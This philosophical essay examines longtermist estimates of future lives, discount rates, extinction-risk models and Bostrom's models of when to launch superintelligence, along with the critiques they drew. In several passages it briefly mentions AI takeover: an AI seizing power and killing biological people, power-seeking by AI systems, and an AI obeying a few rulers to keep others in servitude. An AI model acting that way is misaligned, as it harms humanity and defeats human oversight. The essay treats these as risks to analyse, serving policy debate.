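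| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

These figures describe how many people each place could hold, which may be far more than will live there. People in richer societies tend to have fewer children, and some demographers expect the world's population to peak and then shrink. If each century had half as many people as the one before, all future centuries together would have only as many people as the present one.

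Greaves and MacAskill still think any reasonable estimate of the *expected* number is at least 10²⁴. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so the largest scenario tends to determine it. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself. Newberry's estimate is also higher than 10²⁴, at about 10³⁰ lives, most of them digital. For readers who distrust such calculations, Greaves and MacAskill also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth and no digital minds exist.

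The choice between these estimates can change which use of money appears to do more good. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids would add 300,000 future lives on average under the main estimate, 0.3 under the low one and 0.00003 under the restricted one. Spending $100 on bed nets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future, which is far less than the asteroid search adds under the main estimate but far more than it adds under the restricted one.

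*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that each star could power a computer performing 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The stars could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ a second. If 10 billion biological people lived around each star instead, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

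Both numbers are based on the assumption that civilization will eventually fill the whole region, so that each second of delay means a second less of full use. Bostrom concludes from them that making settlement more likely matters far more than making it happen sooner.

### Whether digital minds belong to humanity

Bostrom's two figures, one for biological people and one for digital minds, differ by a factor of more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵). In Newberry's scenarios, settling space adds more lives than going digital does, and the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ biological lives. But digital minds would also make settlement easier, because they could be kept alive more easily on a journey of thousands of years. Someone who doubts that digital minds are possible should therefore also consider the 10³⁶ figure less likely.

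Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any of our descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, "even if they are non-biological". Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents". These are reasonable choices in an argument about what matters morally, but a charter may use "humanity" more narrowly.

Suppose a dying woman has her mind copied onto a computer, and the copy remembers her childhood and wants to see her grandchildren. Many people would accept that the copy is still a member of humanity. Now suppose a company trains an AI system from scratch and it turns out to be conscious. We might owe it a great deal, but in ordinary usage it is no more part of humanity than a dolphin is. The estimates don't separate these cases, and easy copying could make conscious AI systems far more common than copied people. So a director who takes "humanity" in its ordinary sense should leave out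 most of the digital lives, even if they matter just as much.

A wider definition of humanity would also change what counts as extinction. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI that seized power might go on to settle the stars with a huge workforce of other AIs, whose welfare could matter morally. If those AIs count as part of humanity, an AI could kill every biological person without ending humanity. A developer that cites 10⁴⁵ lives as its reason for caution would then have to explain why a takeover that led to 10⁴⁵ happy AIs would break its promise to benefit humanity.

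Digital lives are also hard to count. If a thousand computers run the same happy mind in sync, it isn't obvious whether there are a thousand lives or one. And if computers can't be conscious, the digital lives counted in the table would have no welfare.

### What discounting does to a distant life

Economists who compare a cost today with a benefit decades away usually apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. Even a low rate has large effects over centuries when applied to lives. At 1%, a life *t* years from now counts 1/1.01ᵗ as much as a life today.

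| Yearly rate | Weight of a life in 100 years | Weight of a life in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.0000004 |

At a 3% annual discount rate, saving one person today is worth more than saving 2.6 million people in 500 years. If the population stays constant, the entire future is worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and half of that value falls within the next 23 years. At 1%, the entire future is worth about 100 undiscounted years. With such discounting, "long-term benefit" would mean little more than the benefit of people now alive and their children.

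Whether a rate like this is defensible depends on the reason for it. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the debate around the standard Ramsey formula, in which the discount rate equals δ + ηg. The term *g* is the yearly growth in consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them, so it makes sense to discount dollars. That doesn't justify discounting their lives, because a rich person's life matters no less than a poor person's.

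The other term, δ, can combine an allowance for extinction with pure time preference. The allowance for extinction reflects the chance that nobody will be alive to receive a future benefit. In his work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. This reduces the weight of a life in 500 years to about 0.61, a much smaller cut than either rate in the table makes. Pure time preference counts a benefit for less merely because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive.

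Ramsey rejected pure time preference in 1928 as "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weakness of the imagination. Parfit pointed out that nobody would discount harms by some percentage per yard, although distant people are often harder to help. If the real reason to give later people less weight is uncertainty or wealth, we should account for that directly, because the date is only a rough proxy for it. Parfit also noted that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

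Some economists reply that public policy should respect people's actual preferences. People demand interest to put off consumption, so a government that used a much lower discount rate would override its citizens' preferences. But someone who prefers a holiday this year to a better one in ten years is choosing between parts of their own life, so their choice is poor evidence of how much they think a stranger's death in 2500 matters.

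A stronger objection is that a zero rate of pure time preference asks too much. If every year counts equally, a small benefit lasting a million years could justify making everyone alive today poor. A positive rate prevents this, but it also implies that a massacre in 500 years hardly matters. It would be more honest to admit that one generation has to sacrifice only so much for others, or that people may care somewhat more about their contemporaries. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that such partiality would justify a discount large enough to defeat their argument.

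They say that nearly all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, but that this view is only "reasonably widespread" among economists. In a survey they cite, 38% of economists who specialize in discounting agreed with a zero rate. They also concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their case for prioritizing the far future.

### Constant risk and the value of survival

A high enough risk of extinction can reduce the expected value of the future even without any pure time preference. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows this with a simple model from Toby Ord. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument the total view, which holds that every good life adds value.

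Suppose each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, this comes to 4*v*. At 10 billion lives a century, we should then expect 40 billion future lives. To expect 100 trillion, we would have to believe the risk is only about 0.01% a century.

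Now suppose a developer reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50*v*. Both gain *v*/2, or half a century's worth of human life. Removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*, because the danger returns in the next century.

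In the model, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk starts at 20% as when it starts at 2%. People who think extinction is likely often assume that this makes preventing it more valuable.

Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% and almost 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%. If every century has the same value, a project that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v*.

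These gains are small only compared with the numbers in Newberry's scenarios. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point gains 0.05*v*, or 500 million lives if each century has 10 billion, compared with 80 million if only people alive today count. Counting possible people therefore adds a lot, but it doesn't make everything else negligible. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be quite valuable but objects to calling the value astronomical.

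### A time of perils

Removing this century's risk gains more if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" when it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and, if we survive, falls permanently to 0.1% a century. Survival is then worth 1,000*v*, with *v* from this century and 999*v* from later ones. Removing today's 20% risk therefore gains 0.2 × 1,000*v*, or 200*v*, compared with *v* under constant risk.

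How long the danger lasts makes a great difference. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a project that removes all of this century's 20% risk.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 10 centuries | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1v |

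Thorstad compares a short period of danger to a weekend when you have a 20% chance of dying each day but can expect a long life if you survive. It would be worth spending a great deal to survive it. If the same danger lasted all year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, so you might as well enjoy the time you had.

So the argument needs some reason to expect the danger to end soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of a hundred or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from an economic model that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they spend more on clean air. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids,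 but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Settlements on Mars would be unlikely to survive a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth.

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that matters most to AI developers, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *x-risk agnosticism*, suggests that a well-designed AI could use universal surveillance to detect threats much better than any police force does now. He also thinks humanity might spread so widely that no disaster could reach all of it. He calls both ideas speculative, but not outrageously unlikely.

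However, an AI that watched everyone for a million years would be a form of lock-in. A developer that relied on it for safety would be betting that nobody had given the AI bad values by mistake. Chappell would want liberal protections against abuse, and those would have to last as long as the surveillance.

The argument also needs the risk to be high now. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading reason to think so, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He argues that seeking some power is very different from seeking that much. He also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do when it could act, but the distinction between some power and total power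 is fair. In the time-of-perils model, if today's risk is 2% instead of 20%, removing it gains 20*v* instead of 200*v*.

### How much a small chance of lasting safety counts

Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. Chappell replies that they don't have to be conclusive, since even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that to deny that the stakes are high on average, someone would have to be almost certain that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero.

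The reply's arithmetic is correct, but its strength depends on how safe later centuries would be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 20% risk will fall to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. Removing this century's risk then gains about 3*v*, which is three times the original result but not astronomical. If the risk could instead fall to one in a million per century, the same 1% chance would raise the gain to about 2,000*v*.

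Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assuming the 1%. The most valuable futures require that risk is very high today, drops within a few centuries, drops by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stays low for perhaps a million years without exception. If each of these four conditions has a one-in-ten chance given the others, the chance of all four is one in 10,000, and a gain of 200,000*v* shrinks to 20*v*.

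He adds that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody gives that a 1% chance, he argues, so a claim about the distant future doesn't deserve 1% just because someone has made it. Chappell replied in the comments that his essay was explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability, and that a time of perils is far more credible than a time of carols.

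Chappell seems right about the carols. People want to avoid extinction and will keep working at it, whereas hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols. This is a reason to assign some chance to lasting safety, but it doesn't support any particular probability, and the calculation is very sensitive to which probability is used.

The constant risk could also be much lower than 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of the two, with 5,000 of those years coming from the lower rate.

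### Not knowing what a decision will do

All these calculations assume that we can tell which actions make the distant future better. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley discuss the objection that nobody can foresee effects so far ahead. For example, a trip to the shops changes who is born centuries from now, and we have no idea whether those people will be better or worse than the people who would otherwise have been born.

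Greaves and MacAskill think the unforeseeable effects of a shopping trip cancel out in expectation, because there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. We can foresee other effects because they lead to states that tend to last. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly stay extinct, so a project that makes extinction less likely has a distant effect we can predict without knowing anything about society in the year 5000. An AI that enforces a ruler's values might also have lasting effects that we can foresee.

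But the developer still has to know that its project makes extinction less likely. Greaves and MacAskill describe people in the Middle Ages who, wanting to help the far future, might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would probably never have thought of supporting science. We may be making a comparable mistake. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational person can only act on the evidence available, and can allow for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" as one more possibility. That seems a good defense of the medieval planners' rationality, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the people they would have attacked.

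The probabilities are often close to guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, every $100 is then worth an expected 100 lives. If both figures were 0.001% instead, $100 would be worth an expected 0.001 lives, less than if it were spent on bed nets. They consider figures that low unreasonable, but admit that the question is contentious and objective guidance is scarce.

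Some philosophers think that with so little evidence we should use a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and call one option better only if it is better under every probability in the range. Suppose a board's advisers disagree about delaying a year for safety testing. Some expect the delay to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while others expect it to raise the risk by a fifth of a percentage point by letting a less careful competitor take the lead. If both views are reasonable, neither option is better throughout the range.

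Larger population estimates don't help the board choose a schedule, because they aren't evidence about which one is safer. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the delay either saves a trillion lives or loses 200 billion, and with 10²⁴ both numbers are ten billion times larger. The larger estimate does give the board a much stronger reason to fund research into which advisers are right.

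## Launching sooner or launching safer

Even if the board's advisers settle their dispute and agree that a delay would make the launch safer, the board must still decide how long to wait, which depends on whose interests it counts. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly counted everyone who might ever live, and he put safety far ahead of speed. When he counted only people already alive, in 2026, most of his calculations favored launching within a few years.

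### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* concludes that, on the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years, even though the paper attributes enormous losses to each second of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so settling space late would lose only a tiny part of what would be lost by never settling it. The 10 million years can be reconstructed as 1% of a billion years.

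He then asked what a person-affecting view implies, describing the view as covering people who exist now and people who will come to exist. In practice, the second group doesn't count because of the non-identity problem.

If no one now alive will live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct. Bostrom thought this would make existential risk very important, but roughly comparable to poverty and disease. He also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that new medicine will let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the benefits of space settlement. Those people would gain enormously, but only if humanity survives and the medicine arrives before they die. Someone who counts only people now alive therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting. In 2003,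 Bostrom did not calculate the best balance between these risks.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he deliberately gives no precise definition. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

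His simplest model offers two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If a launch goes well, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

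(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The general version also allows for a change in how good life is. Launching now increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life becomes twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives without making life better, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

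### How long to wait

A board can also launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. In the next model the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so after *t* years it is p₀e^(−rt). A present person can then expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

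The best launch date depends on how much another year of waiting would reduce the risk and how much would be lost through deaths in that year. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, another year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk is 50%, another year lowers it by five points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so it is better to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

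| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except that the paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model pointed out the mistake in the discussion under the version on the forum LessWrong, and the formula confirms that the reader is right.

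Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch. If research makes the system safe within a year or two, there is no need to wait longer, and if it barely helps, waiting achieves little. Long waits are favored when progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

The reader who found the mistake also worried that a board rerunning the model every year would get the same answer each time and never launch. That doesn't happen in this model, because the risk keeps falling and the wait ends when it reaches a fixed level. A real board might still procrastinate. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

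### Impatience and caution

Three further changes to the model affect how much risk present people should accept. In the table below, the first column of figures follows from the paper's formulas, and the waits come from its tables.

| What the model includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait at 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait at 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
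|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% yearly discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Both of these, and risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At a standard rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes a person's remaining life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, which lowers the 97% figure to 44%.

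If life after the launch is much better, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching at once, because a board that wants people to reach that life has to weigh a safer launch against the deaths of people who wouldn't live to see it.

Risk aversion makes present people more cautious. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. To allow for this, he raises the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value in health economics studies. Doubling those years then makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is not worth taking.

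### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a developer has built a superintelligent system but not yet released it, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10.5%. If the initial risk is 80% and falls at only 5% a year in the five-year stage, the best pause is 6.3 years. These lengths are less precise than they look, because both pauses end exactly where he assumed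 progress would slow down, and different assumptions about the stages would produce different pauses.

He also considers a developer that can choose how quickly to build the system. If building it would take five years by default and the risk is 20%, people alive today do best if the developer builds it immediately, pauses for 1.3 years and then launches. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

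Using tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a date in advance. In another model, a developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. It launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. This raises the expected benefit in all eight scenarios he examines, although in one of them the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because passing tests leads the developer to launch about two years earlier. He points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

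### A launch at 20%, or in ten years at 15%

Counting future people can reverse the decision about when to launch. Suppose a board can launch now with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or in ten years with a 15% risk. As in the simplest models, a person's yearly chance of dying is 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one.

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a present person is alive at the launch | 100% | 78% |
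| Chance that the launch goes well | 80% | 85% |
| Expected years before the launch | 0 | 9 |
| Expected years after the launch | 1,120 | 927 |
| Total | 1,120 | 936 |

Launching now gives each present person about 184 more years on average. On these assumptions, even a perfectly safe launch in ten years would be worse for them, at about 1,099 years, because 22% would die before it happened. Reading 2, which also counts whoever lives later as part of humanity, adds little to the case for waiting because it leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent.

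Now add those generations. With 8 billion people alive, launching now gains them about 1.5 × 10¹² years of life in total. Waiting adds five percentage points to the chance that humanity has a future. If that future contains *F* years of life, each multiplied by whatever weight the board gives a future person's year relative to a present person's, waiting is better when

0.05 × F > 1.5 × 10¹².

So *F* has to exceed about 3 × 10¹³ weighted years, or some 370 billion lives of 80 years each at full weight.

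An Earth-bound humanity that lasts as long as a typical mammal species would include an estimated 10¹⁴ future people. With that many, a weight of about 0.4% each is enough. A director would give them that weight by caring about each future person 1/250 as much as a present person. Someone who gives the total view about a 0.4% chance of being right, and otherwise counts only present people, would get the same result by multiplying stakes by confidence.

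If humanity kept facing a 20% risk of extinction every century, it could expect only about 40 billion more lives. Even if each of them counts fully, that is too few to make the later launch better, so a director can accept the total view and still favor the earlier one. If the future instead lasted billions of years, as the 2003 paper assumes, the same five-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of 50 million years.

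### How many people die while waiting

The example assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once and that a successful one helps everyone equally. It treats the launch as a single event, although developers are more likely to release powerful AI in steps. It leaves out other threats to humanity during the ten years and assumes that, if humanity survives, the future will be equally large and equally good on either schedule. It also assumes that the board knows both risks exactly.

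The assumption that matters most for present people is the death rate. If one person in 40 died every year, a population of 8 billion would have 200 million deaths annually. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the population. A constant rate of 1/40 produces the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are young enough to have decades left.

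The result changes a great deal if about 8% of present people die in the next ten years instead of 22%. Waiting then gives them about 1,104 years of life on average, only 16 fewer than launching now, and counting roughly 30 billion future lives at full weight would make waiting better. If ten years of research also cut the risk to 13% instead of 15%, waiting would be better even if only present people counted. The best wait in the main timing table also lengthens, from eight months to roughly ten years when a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year.

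The correction matters less in the models with a discount rate, because impatient people lose by waiting even if they survive. When Bostrom lowers mortality to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pauses grow only moderately at a 3% discount rate, but much more at 1.5%. He also observes that if people expected aging to slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably favor waiting 50 years.

People alive today also have conflicting interests, which an average does not show. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, and in the example would expect to live about 1,190 years if the launch is delayed, compared with 1,120 if it happens now. Someone with a terminal illness would want to launch immediately. Bostrom recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier date. He argues that this is a further reason to hurry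 if a policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

One possible objection is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so the young have a stronger claim to safety. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

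### Who gets to accept the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is alarmed that someone who helped make existential risk a subject of serious study now argues for speed on behalf of present people alone. That person's paper leaves the impersonal view for future work, which Haggstrom calls "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets the author disown reckless conclusions while other people act on them. Haggstrom holds researchers responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a catastrophe may come before they publish the rest.

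Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion. He does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is normal practice in philosophy. The restriction to "existing people" appears in the paper's subtitle and in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a blog post that introduced the paper in February. But it is missing from some of the paper's most memorable sentences, including the one in the conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate analogy. A busy director could easily remember the analogy and forget that it leaves out future generations.

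The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent, because a patient decides whether to have her own operation, while a board would be deciding for 8 billion people. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the models don't account for consent at all. They measure people's interests in quality-adjusted years of life.

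When a reader raised the same problem, Bostrom answered that analyzing a trade-off doesn't settle who should make the decision. A patient can use a doctor's estimate of the odds and still refuse the operation. This seems right, so even if launching now would lengthen the average life, a developer can't conclude from the paper that it may impose the gamble on everyone.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

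A footnote in the paper allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does, and one reader has objected to this. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is slightly more than the 40 years people have without the launch. Under the simplest model, the launch is therefore an improvement, even though nearly everyone would call it an atrocity.

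The reader adds that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations. The 3% who survive the massacre, about 240 million people, can rebuild and have descendants, while the gamble carries a 97% chance of leaving nobody. So a person who rejects the massacre and gives the future some weight should reject the gamble too.

The argument also applies to the models that recommend waiting. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, people alive today do best if the launch happens when the risk is still about 32%. In the reader's version, that would mean killing about 2.5 billion people to benefit the rest.

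Bostrom made three replies. First, the simplest model shows only that launching raises life expectancy, and he doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. Second, deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. Third, such killing leaves people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

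The first reply is correct and is a good reason not to quote 97% as a safety standard. The second supports a government's decision not to interfere better than a developer's decision to launch, since a company that launches a system does more than allow technology to advance. The third explains why the massacre might be worse than the gamble, but it doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable. The objection shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide when a decision could kill billions of people who never agreed to it. It doesn't prove that the board should never launch at a significant risk, since doctors do operate on patients who may die.

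### Children who are not yet born

People alive today care about others as well as themselves. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might accept a delay to make her grandson safer. Bostrom thinks this effect roughly cancels out, because the grandson also loves his grandmother and might accept more risk to save her.

The symmetry works only among people who are already alive. If the grandmother also cares about great-grandchildren who haven't been born, nobody in the model returns her concern. Haggstrom makes this point about his own care for future generations, which the analysis leaves out. Another reader noted that people also want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said this belonged in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had not done. Still, present people want the world to go on, so a board that counts only their interests would have to consider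 that wish.

A reader of the paper tested how much concern for later generations could lengthen the best wait before launch. The reader took the case in which a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. The best wait would grow from eight months to 11 years, lowering the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people would still expect to live about 1,008 years. In every case from the main timing table, the wait became at least four years, or at least 28 if people would give up half of their life expectancy.

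As the reader recognized, these longer waits are pointless where safety isn't improving, and nobody knows whether people would give up a tenth of their lives. But a sacrifice that leaves someone with a thousand years is not extreme. The paper's short waits depend on present people caring almost exclusively about those already alive.

Readers disagreed about whether that is realistic. One pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years, which would be strange if their citizens cared only about the living. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens and often leave debts to later ones, so the present-people view describes their behavior less badly than the total view does. Both observations can be true of a society that gives later generations a hundredth of the weight it gives its own members. Most of its budget will look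 selfish, but in the example above that weight is more than enough to favor the delay if 10¹⁴ people are still to come.

### Doubts about living for 1,400 years

In all these models, present people's reward is a much longer or better life, so it matters whether they would get it. Bostrom said he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He rightly added that the exact number matters much less in the models with a discount rate.

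In the example of the ten-year delay, the result depends on both the death rate and the average number of years a successful launch gives present people. With a yearly death rate of 1/40, launching now is better for them if that average is more than about 64 years, which is a modest requirement for a technology that might cure most diseases. With the more realistic death rate, the average has to be several hundred years, which requires something close to a cure for aging.

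Everyone would also need access to the treatment. If only about 3,000 billionaires received it, a case one reader raised, each would live for 1,400 years, but average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Treatments usually get cheaper, and a superintelligence might make them very cheap. But a company that justifies a risk by the benefit to everyone alive needs some reason to expect that everyone will benefit.

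There may be safer ways to live longer than building superintelligence. Several readers complained that the paper tests what would happen if medicine improved without superintelligence, but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-aging medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. So would cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thinks current methods may have a decent chance of working, but hardly anyone signs up for them. Anti-aging medicine has advanced slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In that case, patients would have less to lose from a pause once such AI exists.

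A long life after launch might also be a miserable one. In the simplest models, a launch leads to either a good life or death for everyone, and the formula for the highest acceptable risk applies only if life after launch is worth living. One reader objected that an AI might obey a few powerful people, who could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, a 10% chance of one cancels out a 10% chance of the other. People alive today would then have a much stronger reason to wait, if waiting makes servitude less likely. They would also have a personal interest in preventing lock-in, since they would live under it.

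### Future people on both sides of a pause

Advocates of pausing AI development often appeal to future generations, who will never exist if an AI kills everyone. Opponents can appeal to the same generations, because a pause might put them in greater danger.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If only careful developers stop, less scrupulous ones may take the lead. A pause with an exception for national security could move the work into the military, with less oversight and more emphasis on weapons. If computers and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, before anyone has had time to prepare. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which would deprive every later generation of whatever superintelligence might have given them. Enforcing a worldwide ban could push governments towards totalitarianism, a form of lock-in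 that people who favor a pause want to avoid.

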